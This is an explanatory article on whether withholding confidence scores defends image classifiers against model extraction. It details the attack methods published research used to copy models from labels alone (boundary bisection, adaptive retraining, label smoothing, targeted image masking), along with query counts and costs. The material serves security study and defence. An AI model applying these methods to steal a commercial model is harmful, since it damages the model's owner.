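# Returning only the top predicted label as a defence against model extraction and transfer attacks

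## Labels, scores and the case for withholding scores

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph as a cat, a dog or a fox. Many companies run classifiers on their own servers and charge for each query. The customer sends an input and receives a prediction, but never sees the model. The model computes a numerical score for every class, and the company decides how many of those scores to return. A label-only service returns no scores, only a hard label, which is the name of the highest-scoring class.

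Companies might withhold scores to defend against two kinds of attack. In model extraction, also called model stealing, a customer collects enough answers to build a copy of the model. A customer can also use the answers to search for inputs that fool the model. Both attacks rely on what the service returns, so returning less should slow them down. Withholding scores is also easy and doesn't alter the model or its top prediction.

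### From logits to a label

Suppose a service sorts animal photographs into cat, dog and fox, and a customer uploads a picture of a cat. The last layer of the network produces three raw scores, or logits: 3.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and −1.0 for fox. Logits have no natural scale, so the model usually turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

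probability of class i = e^(logit i) ÷ sum of e^(logit j) over all classes j

The three exponentials are 20.09, 12.18 and 0.37, which add up to 32.64. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, which make up the score vector, or soft label. The hard label is the class with the highest probability, "cat".

Both steps lose information. Softmax loses only the overall level of the logits, so logits of 13.0, 12.5 and 9.0 would give the same probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities can still calculate the gaps between the logits. Keeping only the top label loses nearly everything else. A much clearer photograph, with logits of 6.0, 0.5 and −1.0, gets a cat probability above 0.99 but the same label, "cat".

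The loss matters most to an attacker who experiments. Suppose the attacker alters a few pixels of the first photograph, and the logits for cat and dog move to 2.9 and 2.6. The cat probability falls from 0.62 to 0.57 and the dog probability rises from 0.37 to 0.42. An attacker who sees these scores knows that the alteration pushed the picture towards "dog", and by how much. If the model returns only labels, the attacker sees "cat" both times. The label changes only when the picture crosses the decision boundary, which here is the set of inputs where the cat and dog logits tie.

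Services can also return more than the top label but less than the full set of logits. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguish five levels of output in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), and later work has kept their list.

| Level | What the service returns | Answer for the first cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The top class | cat |
| Label and score | The top class and its probability | cat 0.62 |
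| Top-k scores | The k most probable classes with their probabilities | cat 0.62, dog 0.37 (k = 2) |
| Scores | Every class with its probability | cat 0.62, dog 0.37, fox 0.01 |
| Logits | Every class with its raw score | cat 3.0, dog 2.5, fox −1.0 |

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, number the same levels S1 to S5 and rank the label alone as the hardest for an attacker, since with two classes it carries a single bit per query. How much more information one level gives than another depends on the number of classes. The top label and its probability give the whole score vector when there are two classes, because the probabilities sum to 1, but leave 999 probabilities unknown when there are a thousand.

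An operator can also return scores but degrade them by rounding or adding noise. This defence is label-preserving if it never changes the top label. Returning only the label is the extreme case, because it removes the scores entirely.

### Three ways to copy a model

The target model is the model under attack, and the substitute model is the attacker's copy of it. What counts as a good substitute depends on why the attacker wants one. Jagielski and colleagues define three goals and separate theft, where the attacker wants to own a useful classifier without paying to develop it, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to study the copy to attack the original.

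The easiest goal in model extraction is accuracy, which is how often the substitute gives the true label on test data. A thief may care about little else. Fidelity is how often the substitute and the target give the same label, right or wrong. Suppose the target labels 90 of 100 test photographs correctly. A substitute that labels all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of only 90%, while one that copies every answer of the target, including the ten mistakes, has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. Fidelity also depends on the inputs chosen for the comparison. Two models can agree on nearly all ordinary photographs and disagree on tampered ones, which are the ones that matter when an attacker uses the substitute to prepare attacks on the target.

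Functional equivalence is the most demanding goal. The substitute must give the same output as the target on every possible input, including random noise. It does not need identical weights. In the common type of network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, doubling all the weights and the bias feeding into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it gives exactly the same behaviour. No query can distinguish the two versions. An attacker who sees only hard labels also cannot determine how confident the target is, because doubling every logit of a classifier changes its probabilities but none of its labels.

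Terms vary between papers, so a reported 95% can mean quite different things. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) use "extraction accuracy" for agreement with the target, which is fidelity in the sense above. In their survey of the field, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) also found fidelity called "agreement", "similarity" and "approximation accuracy", and substitutes called "surrogate", "knockoff" and "clone".

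### Inputs that fool the model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a model might label an altered photograph of a cat "dog", although a person would still see a cat. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes most increase the model's error. Customers of a prediction service don't have the weights, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes three ways to create adversarial examples without them in its taxonomy of attacks.

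In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the target with slightly different inputs and uses the scores to see which changes bring the model closer to a wrong prediction. In a decision-based attack, the attacker also queries the target but uses only its labels, typically moving along the decision boundary to find a point close to the original input. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example on another model, whose weights are available, and then submits it to the target.

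Transfer attacks work because an input that fools one model often fools others, and they work better the more alike the models are. A high-fidelity substitute is therefore useful for preparing them, so a defence against extraction might also protect against some adversarial examples. But an attacker can also prepare the examples on models trained without querying the target.

### What a query costs

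Most of these attacks are limited by a query budget, the number of queries that an attacker can make or afford. When Tramèr and colleagues surveyed commercial services in 2016, Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction and Google set a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000. A million queries would have cost $100 on Amazon and $500 at Google's minimum rate. Amazon's service took about a tenth of a second to answer, so a million queries sent one after another would have taken a little over a day.

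Operators can also shrink an attacker's query budget. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends limiting how often each user may query the model, partly because slower attacks leave more time to detect them. Such limits matter a great deal for a label-only service, because a defence that multiplies the necessary queries by a hundred may stop an attacker whose account allows a few thousand queries a day but hardly hinder one willing to pay $10,000 for the model.

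### Where the idea came from

Research on learning from labels alone is older than the services that now consider returning only labels as a defence. In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, Baum (1991) studied a learner that picks its own inputs and asks an "oracle", which could be a human expert, for the right answers. The purpose was to train networks, not to steal them. Training even very small networks from a fixed set of examples is intractable in the worst case, and Baum wanted to know whether queries would help.

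Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, explain the method for networks whose units are simple on-off switches. The learner takes two inputs with different labels and queries the point halfway between them. The half whose ends have different labels must contain a point where the label changes, so the learner repeats the process on that half. Each query adds one bit of precision. The point where the label changes lies on the flat surface where one hidden unit turns on or off, and with enough points on that surface the learner can solve for the unit's weights. Carlini and colleagues credit Baum with first posing the hard-label version of the extraction problem.

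*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies a spammer who sends messages to a test account and watches which ones the filter blocks. The spammer wants a message that gets through with as few changes as possible to the sales pitch, not a complete copy of the filter. Lowd and Meek proved that finding such a message is feasible for filters that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the features vary continuously, searches much like Baum's recover the relative weights to any desired precision. If each feature only records whether a word is present, even finding out whether a given word ever affects the verdict can be intractable. Their algorithm still finds a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, so an attacker can succeed while knowing rather little about the model.

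Commercial prediction services then made the attacker's work easier by returning confidence values along with the label. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all did this when Tramèr and colleagues examined their services, and Amazon gave 16 significant digits. The researchers' main attacks used each value to form an equation in the model's unknown weights. They then considered leaving out the confidence values, which they called the "natural countermeasure". This put the attacker back in the older label-only setting studied by Baum and by Lowd and Meek, and the same paper reported that extraction was still possible there but took more queries. The proposal was therefore known to be an incomplete defence from the start, and its supporters have had to argue that the increase in queries is large enough to matter.

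Withholding scores has since become standard advice. OWASP includes it in a control called "obscure confidence", which also covers returning coarser scores, and expects the control to make attacks "harder, slower, and less reliable".

### Four premises

The case for returning only labels rests on four claims. The first three concern security, and the last concerns what honest customers lose without scores.

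1. A label reveals much less than a score vector. The two cat photographs make this look obvious, but they are invented. Suppose a real classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.9999 on nearly every input. Rounded to two decimals, its score vector would then say little that the label had not said already. Evidence against the premise would be a measurement showing that, on the inputs attackers actually send and at the precision services actually offer, the label is enough to predict most of the vector.

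2. Attacks need the information that the service withholds. This may hold for one goal and fail for another. An attack that solves equations for the weights plainly uses the numbers. A thief who wants an accurate classifier may not need them, since people ordinarily train classifiers on examples that carry a class name and nothing else. An attack that reached its goal from labels with about as many queries as it needs with scores would refute the premise for that goal. So would a transfer attack that succeeded without querying the target, because the service would then have nothing to withhold.

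3. Attackers cannot cheaply rebuild the missing information with more queries. OWASP itself warns that they can estimate confidence by varying an input slightly and watching for a change of label. Twenty halvings of the line between a cat photograph and a dog photograph locate the decision boundary to about one part in a million of the line's length, for a fifth of a cent at Amazon's 2016 price. One such search says little about the whole model, so what matters is how many searches an attack requires. To refute the premise, an attack has to work within a realistic rate limit and for less than the stolen model or the successful deception is worth. A proof that the number of queries grows only moderately with the size of the model does not settle this, because moderate growth can still end in an unaffordable bill.

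4. Honest users can do without the scores. Tramèr and colleagues made this a condition of the defence: the stripped-down service must still be useful in honest applications. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, gives class scores as an example of output that a system may expose without needing it to function. OWASP makes an exception for uses such as medical decision support, where the doctor needs to know how sure the model is, and advises rounding the scores or adding noise there instead. What would count against the premise is evidence that customers act on the numbers, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer, and that they make more or costlier mistakes once the numbers are gone.

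## How much one label reveals

A hard label from a classifier with C classes carries at most log2(C) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. This limit is 1 bit for two classes, about 3.3 for ten and about 10 for a thousand. A score vector from the same classifier contains C − 1 free numbers, each of which can have many digits. *Dataset Distillation as Data Compression* (2025) estimates that storing one score vector for a 1,000-class problem takes about 15,456 bits. That is about 1,500 times as much as the label.

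These counts support the premise that a label reveals much less than a score vector, but neither measures what an attacker learns. A label carries its full log2(C) bits only if the attacker considers every class equally likely beforehand. With two classes and a substitute that already predicts the target's labels correctly 99% of the time, one more ordinary query yields about 0.08 bits on average. Score vectors also contain many digits an attacker could have worked out from earlier answers. A better measure is how much each answer narrows down what the target model could be.

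### A model with two unknowns

Take a classifier with a single input feature x and two classes, "yes" and "no". Its probability for "yes" is

p = σ(4x − 1), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

With two classes, softmax reduces to σ(t), where t is the gap between the two logits. The service returns "yes" when p is at least 0.5, which happens when x is at least 0.25. Suppose the attacker knows that the model has the form σ(ax + b) but doesn't know a or b.

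If the service returns scores, two queries are enough to copy the model exactly, apart from rounding. The score is 0.2689 at x = 0 and 0.9526 at x = 1. The attacker inverts σ by computing ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which gives −1 and 3. So b = −1 and a + b = 3, which makes a = 4.

If the service returns only labels, the attacker sees "no" at 0 and "yes" at 1 and can bisect the interval between them, as Baum and Lang's learner did. Twenty labels from this bisection locate the boundary, which is at 0.25, to within about one millionth. No label-only method can guarantee that precision with fewer, because distinguishing 2^20 positions takes 20 bits and each label provides at most one.

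The attacker still doesn't know a or b, only that the boundary −b ÷ a is 0.25. The model σ(40x − 10) has the same boundary and returns the same label for every x, so the attacker can't distinguish it from the original, however many labels they collect. Its scores are very different, though. At x = 0.3, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.88, while the original gives 0.55.

With the steeper model, scores can also lose their advantage over labels. Its probabilities at 0 and 1 are so extreme that a service rounding to two decimals would return 0.00 and 1.00, which reveal no more than the labels. To learn more, the attacker would have to query between about 0.12 and 0.38, where the rounded scores still vary.

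### What labels never reveal

The same ambiguity affects every classifier that returns its highest-scoring class. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, as in the doubling described earlier, or adding the same function of the input to each of them leaves the label unchanged, so labels can't reveal either change. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) states both limits, even though its attack recovers the weights of small deep networks from labels alone. Softmax already removes the added function, so returning labels instead of probabilities additionally hides the scale.

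For a linear model with several classes, returning only the top label hides just one thing that softmax probabilities would reveal, the model's overall scale. The boundary between cat and dog gives the difference between their weights up to an unknown factor, and the same holds for dog and fox and for cat and fox. The cat–dog difference plus the dog–fox difference must equal the cat–fox difference. Unless the boundaries are parallel, any one factor therefore determines the other two, so only one scale for the whole model remains unknown.

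Engineers face a similar problem in one-bit compressed sensing, where they reconstruct an unknown vector from the signs of weighted sums of its entries. These signs alone can reveal the vector's direction but not its length. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) proves that adding a known, nonzero offset to each sum before taking the sign makes the length recoverable. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) reports that with random offsets, the errors in both length and direction can shrink exponentially.

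An attacker can't normally add such an offset to a logit inside the service. Changing the input doesn't help, because the effect on the logit grows with the same unknown scale. But a service that returns only labels would provide such an offset if it let customers set the threshold for "yes". With the threshold at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the label of σ(4x − 1) changes at about 0.80 and that of σ(40x − 10) at about 0.30. Bisecting at each of two thresholds would recover both unknowns, so an operator who wants to hide the scale has to fix the threshold as well.

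### What the difference cost attackers in 2016

Lowd and Meek extended bisection to linear classifiers with many features. Their attacker starts with one input from each class and changes the first input's features to match the second's, one at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. Since the scale of the weights is arbitrary, the attacker sets that weight to 1 or −1, depending on the direction of the flip. The attacker then bisects along this feature to find a point almost exactly on the boundary, and steps back from it by one unit. From there, the attacker changes each of the other features in turn and measures how far it must move to flip the label.

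Suppose the logit is 4x + 2y − 1. The attacker gives x a weight of 1, finds the boundary at x = 0.25 with y = 0, and steps back by 1 to x = −0.75. Now y must rise by 2 to flip the label, so the weight of y is half that of x. The attacker learns the ratio of the weights, but not the values 4 and 2. The number of labels needed per feature grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries such attacks need than attacks that use scores. They trained target models on public and synthetic data sets and assumed that the attacker knew the type of model. For binary logistic regression, which is the model σ(ax + b) with more features, each score gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so the attack takes d + 1 queries. This came to 41 queries on average and 113 at most, regardless of the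 size of the training set. The copies agreed with their targets on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than one billionth.

The Lowd–Meek attack needed about 2,050 labels on average for the same models, and 5,650 at most. Adaptive retraining needed fewer. In this method, the attacker labels some random inputs, trains a substitute on them, requests labels for inputs where the substitute is least certain, and trains again. With 827 labels on average, the substitute agreed with the target on over 99% of tested inputs. Adaptive retraining also worked when the service itself converted categories into numerical features. This conversion stops the Lowd–Meek attack because the attacker can no longer vary one feature at a time.

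The gap was wider for logistic regression with more than two classes, where the Lowd–Meek attack does not apply. The researchers also tested neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units.

| Target model | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary logistic regression | 41, for full agreement | 2,050 with Lowd–Meek | 50 |
| Binary logistic regression | 41, for full agreement | 827 with adaptive retraining, for over 99% agreement | 20 |
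| Multiclass logistic regression | 260, for full agreement | 26,000, for over 99.9% agreement | 100 |
| Neural network | 5,410, for over 99.9% agreement | 108,200, for 99.16% agreement on test data and 98.24% on random inputs | 20 |

The ratio of 20 for neural networks understates the difference, because the label-only copies also matched the target less closely. Increasing the number of scores tenfold, to 54,100, produced copies that agreed with the target on every tested input. For the networks, choosing inputs near the decision boundary was little better than choosing them at random, although it had helped a lot with linear models.

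An attacker can also use a score to identify which part of a model produced an answer. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of tests into "leaves", each with a label and a confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues identified each leaf by its label and confidence together, then varied one feature at a time to find where the leaf changed. One tree built from tax data had 318 leaves, each with a different combination, and the attack copied it completely with 29,609 queries. The tree had only 51 class labels, so labels alone could not have distinguished all the leaves. The researchers did not try to copy trees from labels alone.

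These results support the premise at the precision services offered in 2016. Even rounded to two decimals, the probabilities from multiclass models remained far more useful than labels. But all the targets were small, and the extra cost was low. At Amazon's 2016 price, 26,000 labels would have cost $2.60 and 108,200 labels about $11.

Better query selection has since reduced the gap for linear models. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) treats the attack as active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Locating a boundary along one feature to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples but only log(1/ε) chosen ones, so twenty chosen labels can replace roughly a million random ones. For a linear classifier with d features, the paper cites an algorithm that needs about 2d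 × log(1/ε) labels. Here ε is the distance between the true and estimated weight vectors after both are scaled to length 1, so the unknown scale doesn't count as an error.

With scores, the same classifier takes about d queries. Returning only labels multiplies that number by about 2 × log(1/ε), regardless of the number of features. For an error of one in a thousand, that is a factor of 14 if the logarithm is natural. In their tests, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied most linear classifiers with about 900 labels, or nine cents' worth of Amazon predictions. A label contains little information, but an attacker copying a simple model can choose queries that make nearly all of it useful.

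### Highest-scoring labels and sampled labels

So far the label has always been the class with the highest score. A service could instead draw the label at random according to the model's probabilities. For the first cat photograph, it would return "cat" on 62% of queries, "dog" on 37% and "fox" on 1%.

Repeating a query reveals nothing new about the model if the service always returns the highest-scoring class. If it instead samples a class from the model's predicted probabilities, the attacker can send the same photograph many times and estimate a class's probability p from how often it is returned. The typical error in that estimate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) after n repeats, which for the cat photograph is about 0.05 after 100 queries and 0.005 after 10,000. Each additional decimal place requires a hundred times as many queries.

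Sampling a label from the model's probabilities also reveals the scale of the logits. At x = 0, the model σ(4x − 1) returns "yes" about 27% of the time, while σ(40x − 10) does so about once in 22,000 queries. Repeating the query twenty times would nearly always distinguish the two models, but no number of top labels could. Sampling is equivalent to adding random noise to the logits and then choosing the largest. The attacker can recover the scale because the noise has a known distribution, as in one-bit compressed sensing. An operator who randomises answers this way therefore weakens the defence.

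### Learning rates with and without probabilities

Much of the theory on learning from labels comes from research on distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". An attacker's substitute model is a student trained without the consent of the teacher's owner. The theory applies only partly to a label-only service, because it assumes that labels are sampled from the teacher's predicted probabilities, whereas the service always returns the most probable label.

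Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, considered a teacher with S possible inputs and A possible labels. The student receives n examples with inputs drawn at random, and each label is a sample from the teacher's probabilities. The error is the total variation distance between the two models' probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over inputs. Zhao and Zhu proved how fast this error can fall in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors:

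| What the student sees for each input | Error after n examples | Examples for an error of 0.01 with S = 100 and A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A sampled label | √(SA/n) | 10,000,000 |
| A sampled label and its probability | SA/n | 100,000 |
| All the probabilities | S/n | 10,000 |

The last column ignores constant factors, so only the proportions are meaningful. A student with sampled labels must estimate probabilities from frequencies, and halving the error takes four times as many examples. If each example comes with one probability, the student doesn't need to count frequencies, but it still has to encounter each label. A full vector gives the probabilities of all the labels for an input at once, so the only remaining error comes from inputs the student hasn't yet seen.

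If the service returns only the highest-scoring label, the result depends on what the attacker wants to copy. The error in the copied probabilities never falls to zero, because no amount of data reveals whether "cat" had a probability of 0.62 or 0.99. An attacker who only wants matching labels can treat the target as a teacher that gives its top class a probability of 1. Zhao and Zhu's bound for such a teacher falls as S/n, the same rate as with full score vectors, so withholding the scores does not seem to hinder this attacker.

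This is consistent with the large gaps that Tramèr and colleagues measured. Zhao and Zhu's student learns a lookup table, in which the answer for one input gives no information about the answer for any other. In a logistic regression, a few precise scores determine the weights and therefore the label of every input. Scores have an advantage for copying labels because of this kind of structure, and the advantage is greatest when the attacker knows the form of the model.

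Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, studied a student trained for accuracy. In their setting, ordinary labels are also random draws, but from the true class probabilities. If 37% of photographs like the first one show dogs, a training set will label some of them "dog". A student trained on the true probabilities is given 0.62 and 0.37 each time instead of a single label. Menon and colleagues proved that using these probabilities never increases the variance of the student's training objective, and that it makes no difference when each input has only one possible label. In their simulation with ten features, the probabilities helped noticeably with small training sets, and the advantage shrank as the sets grew towards 500 examples.

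A label-only service also removes this randomness, since it returns "cat" for the same photograph every time. But it introduces a different error by treating a 62% chance as certainty, and more queries don't correct this. "Cat" is still the best single answer, so whether this error harms a thief depends on how the student model generalises.

Scores help an attacker copy a model only if they are good estimates of the class probabilities. Menon and colleagues trained teachers of different depths on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and used each to train the same small student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. The scores of an accurate but overconfident target model may therefore help an attacker less than the number of scores suggests.

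Scores can also contain information about inputs that the attacker never queried. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to memorise 6,000 random number sequences, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes. They then trained student models on GPT-2's score vectors for some of the sequences. A student trained on 80% of the sequences classified 65% of the rest correctly, and one trained on only 20% classified 21% of the rest correctly. Because the classes were random, the labels of some sequences carry no information about the labels of others, so a student trained only on labels would do no better than guessing, which succeeds 0.1% of the time.

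The effect depended on how much of the score vector remained. Behrens and Zdeborová divided the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. For GPT-2 they used a temperature of 20, which makes small differences between unlikely classes easier to learn from. An attacker who receives precise probabilities can do the same, because the gaps between logits can be calculated from them. As the temperature approaches zero, the vector turns into a hard label and the additional information disappears. In a separate test on modular arithmetic, students trained at a temperature of 0.1 performed the same whichever teacher they had learned from. In other experiments with small networks, setting the lowest scores to zero also reduced accuracy on the unseen inputs, so some of the information that a label-only service withholds is in the scores of very unlikely classes.

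## Training a substitute model from labels alone

A few dozen scores are enough to solve for the weights of a logistic regression, but commercial image classifiers are usually deep networks with millions of weights. An attacker who only wants a working copy can ignore the weights and use the target model as a cheap annotator, paying the service to label a set of inputs and training a new network on the answers. Since training needs only class names, the attack is still possible when the service withholds its scores. The value of the defence depends on how much worse the copy becomes and how many extra queries would make up the difference.

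### Choosing inputs, querying and training

The attacker first needs inputs to send to the target. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts attacks by how these inputs relate to the target's training data. The attack is easiest when the attacker has data of the same kind and hardest when they have no real data at all. Many attackers are between these extremes and use photographs from a large public collection, even if most show things the target was never trained to recognise. The target still assigns one of its classes to each photograph.

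The attacker stores every answer and trains the substitute to reproduce it. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which for one input is

loss = −(p₁ × ln q₁ + p₂ × ln q₂ + …)

where the p values are the target's probabilities and the q values are the substitute's. If the service returns only a label, the attacker sets p to 1 for that class and 0 for all the others.

The target gives the first cat photograph probabilities of 0.62 for cat, 0.37 for dog and 0.01 for fox. If the substitute gives 0.99 for cat and 0.005 for each of the others, its loss against the label "cat" is only 0.01, so training on the label hardly changes it. Its loss against the scores is 2.02, compared with 0.71 for a substitute that matches the target's probabilities. Training on scores therefore lowers the substitute's probability for cat towards 0.62, while training on labels raises it towards 1.

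### What the scores add

An attacker can learn from the losing classes' scores which classes the target model scores as similar. In *Black-Box Dissector*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) sent a photograph from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, to a classifier for 200 species of bird. The two highest scores were 0.14 for "Anna hummingbird" and 0.12 for "common yellowthroat", and each came from a different part of the picture. A label-only service would have returned "Anna hummingbird" without its low score, and a substitute trained on that label would learn nothing from the part of the picture that looks like a yellowthroat.

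The two scores also show that the photograph is close to the decision boundary between the two species, which the label alone would not reveal.

Wang and colleagues found that attackers face a second problem when their query images have little to do with the target's task. Many of the labels are then nearly arbitrary, and a substitute trained on them tends to memorise them instead of learning rules that work on new images. In their tests, replacing scores with labels reduced the accuracy of earlier attacks by up to 30.5%.

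### The same attack with and without scores

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, compared several ways of altering a service's outputs, and their tests included both full scores and the top label alone. They trained four target models on public image sets, namely Caltech256 (256 object classes), CUB200 (200 bird species), CIFAR-100 and its ten-class counterpart, CIFAR-10.

The attacker sent each target 50,000 natural images, taken from ImageNet for the first two targets and from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes, for the other two. The substitute had the same architecture as the target and started from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet. Tang and colleagues then measured extraction accuracy on the target's own test images.

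Another version of the attack uses synthetic queries. The attacker starts with 1,000 natural images and trains a first substitute on the target's answers. The attacker then alters each image in small steps that push the substitute's prediction towards a randomly chosen class, sends the altered images to the target, and trains again. The table shows the results of plain training, which doesn't try to recover the missing scores.

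| Target model | Accuracy of the target | Natural images, scores | Natural images, labels | Synthetic images, scores | Synthetic images, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 85.7% | 83.0% | 72.5% | 63.2% | 29.9% |
| CUB200 | 82.2% | 71.3% | 49.1% | 28.5% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 55.5% | 40.5% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.3% | 83.5% | 75.5% | 62.6% |

The second premise, that attacks need the withheld information, looks weak for CIFAR-10. An attacker with natural images but no scores gets a copy that is 83.5% accurate, less than four percentage points below the copy an attacker gets with scores. The premise is much better supported for the bird classifier, because the label-only copy misidentifies half the birds.

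Fidelity followed the same pattern. For the strongest attack in each case, withholding the scores reduced agreement with the target from 79.7% to 57.6% on CUB200, but only from 89.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10.

The experiment's design limits what we can learn from these figures about real thefts. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture, or who can't start from the same pretrained weights, would probably do worse both with and without scores. The comparison also fixes the number of starting images, so it measures how much quality the attacker loses but not how many more labels would restore it.

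### Why some models lose more than others

Tang and colleagues attribute the small loss on CIFAR-10 to its small number of classes. If the target assigns labels evenly across classes, 50,000 labels provide 5,000 examples of each CIFAR-10 class but only 250 of each bird species. Returning only the label also withholds more information for the birds, because a full answer contains 199 independent probabilities instead of nine.

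The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though. Caltech256 has more classes than CUB200, yet with natural images its copy lost 10.5 points and the bird copy lost 22.2. The likely reason is how well the query images match the task. Many ImageNet photographs show the kinds of objects in Caltech256, and for a clear picture of such an object, the label gives nearly all the information in the scores. Most ImageNet photographs don't show a bird. The bird classifier still returns a species for them, and its scores for the other species contain information that the label leaves out, as in the hummingbird example.

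Synthetic queries made the loss larger on three of the four targets. It rose from 10.5 points to 33 on Caltech256 and from about four to 13 on CIFAR-10. On CUB200 it fell from 22 points to 17, but only because the synthetic attack had reached just 28.5% with scores.

Small alterations to an image suit label-only attacks poorly because they often leave the label unchanged. When the label does change, the image may still look like the old class to a person, and the substitute then learns the wrong class for it. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, observed such wrong labels with a similar method and found that sending real images worked better.

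### Averaging labels over altered copies

An attacker can rebuild part of a score vector by querying several versions of the same image. In Tang and colleagues' version of the smoothing attack, the attacker makes three copies of each image by random cropping and mirroring, queries all three, and averages the outputs. The attacker then trains the substitute on the original image, using the average as the soft label.

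If the model labels the three copies of the first cat photograph "cat", "dog" and "cat", the average is 0.67 for cat and 0.33 for dog, close to the true scores of 0.62 and 0.37. It would label all three copies of the much clearer cat photograph "cat". The average only roughly approximates the true scores, because it measures how often cropping or mirroring moves the picture across the decision boundary, and with three copies it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

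| Target model | Labels, plain training | Labels, smoothing | Scores, plain training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 72.5% | 75.8% | 83.0% | 32% |
| CUB200 | 49.1% | 53.3% | 71.3% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 86.2% | 87.3% | 70% |

Smoothing worked best of the label-only attacks Tang and colleagues tried. Another attack trained a small network to guess the missing scores, using examples from models the attacker had built for this. Compared with plain training, it gained at most 1.6 points on natural images and did slightly worse on the bird images.

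Smoothing also triples the number of queries, from 50,000 to 150,000, but the gain with labels seems to come mostly from the rebuilt scores rather than the extra queries. With full scores, averaging over three copies made the substitute worse for Caltech256 and CUB200, changed nothing for CIFAR-100 and added only half a point for CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues did not test whether 150,000 labels for different images would have worked even better.

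### How many labels replace a score

Lee and colleagues estimated how many more queries an attacker needs when the target returns only labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a substitute trained on the target's scores for 300 images agreed with the target on 97% of test images. A substitute trained on labels alone reached 96% with 19,200 images, 64 times as many. They capped every run at 50,000 queries and gave the substitute the same architecture as the target.

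This figure of 64 has become the paper's headline result, but it applies only to MNIST, and withholding scores does not increase the number of queries by a fixed factor. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that the substitute needed 4,800 queries with scores and 19,200 with labels alone to reach 78% agreement, a ratio of four. The MNIST ratio is especially large because the label-only attack was slowest at the beginning and was compared with a substitute that had already succeeded after 300 images.

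The attack is inexpensive at either ratio. Lee and colleagues reported that image classification services charged about $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At those prices, the extra 14,400 queries on CIFAR-10 would have cost $14 to $144. The smoothing attack's 150,000 queries would have cost $150 to $1,500 and taken 30 days on an account limited to 5,000 queries a day. The third premise, that attackers can't cheaply rebuild what the service withholds, is hard to defend for CIFAR-10 at these prices. It is more plausible for CUB200, where three times as many queries recovered less than a fifth of the loss.

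### Getting more from each label

Attackers can also choose their queries more carefully. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that uses a second query to find the runner-up class. It computes which part of an image the substitute relies on most, covers a rectangle there with random pixels, and sends the result to the target. For the hummingbird photograph, covering the right area could make the target return "common yellowthroat". If the label doesn't change, the substitute has been relying on the wrong part of the image, and training it on both versions corrects this.

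To limit memorisation, the attack also covers random parts of further images, averages the substitute's predictions for the damaged copies, and uses the averages as soft labels. This step requires no queries. With 30,000 labels, the full attack reached 80.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.4% for plain training on randomly chosen images. The result fell to 76.1% without the targeted covering and to 79.0% without the averaged predictions. Wang and colleagues also copied a waste-sorting classifier sold on Amazon's online marketplace, and their copy was 7 to 13 points more accurate than those from two earlier methods.

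In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained five substitutes with different architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, instead of one. The attack queries the target on images where the five disagree, since at least one must be wrong about the target's answer. Once the query budget runs out, it also trains on further images on which all five agree with at least 90% confidence, without querying the target.

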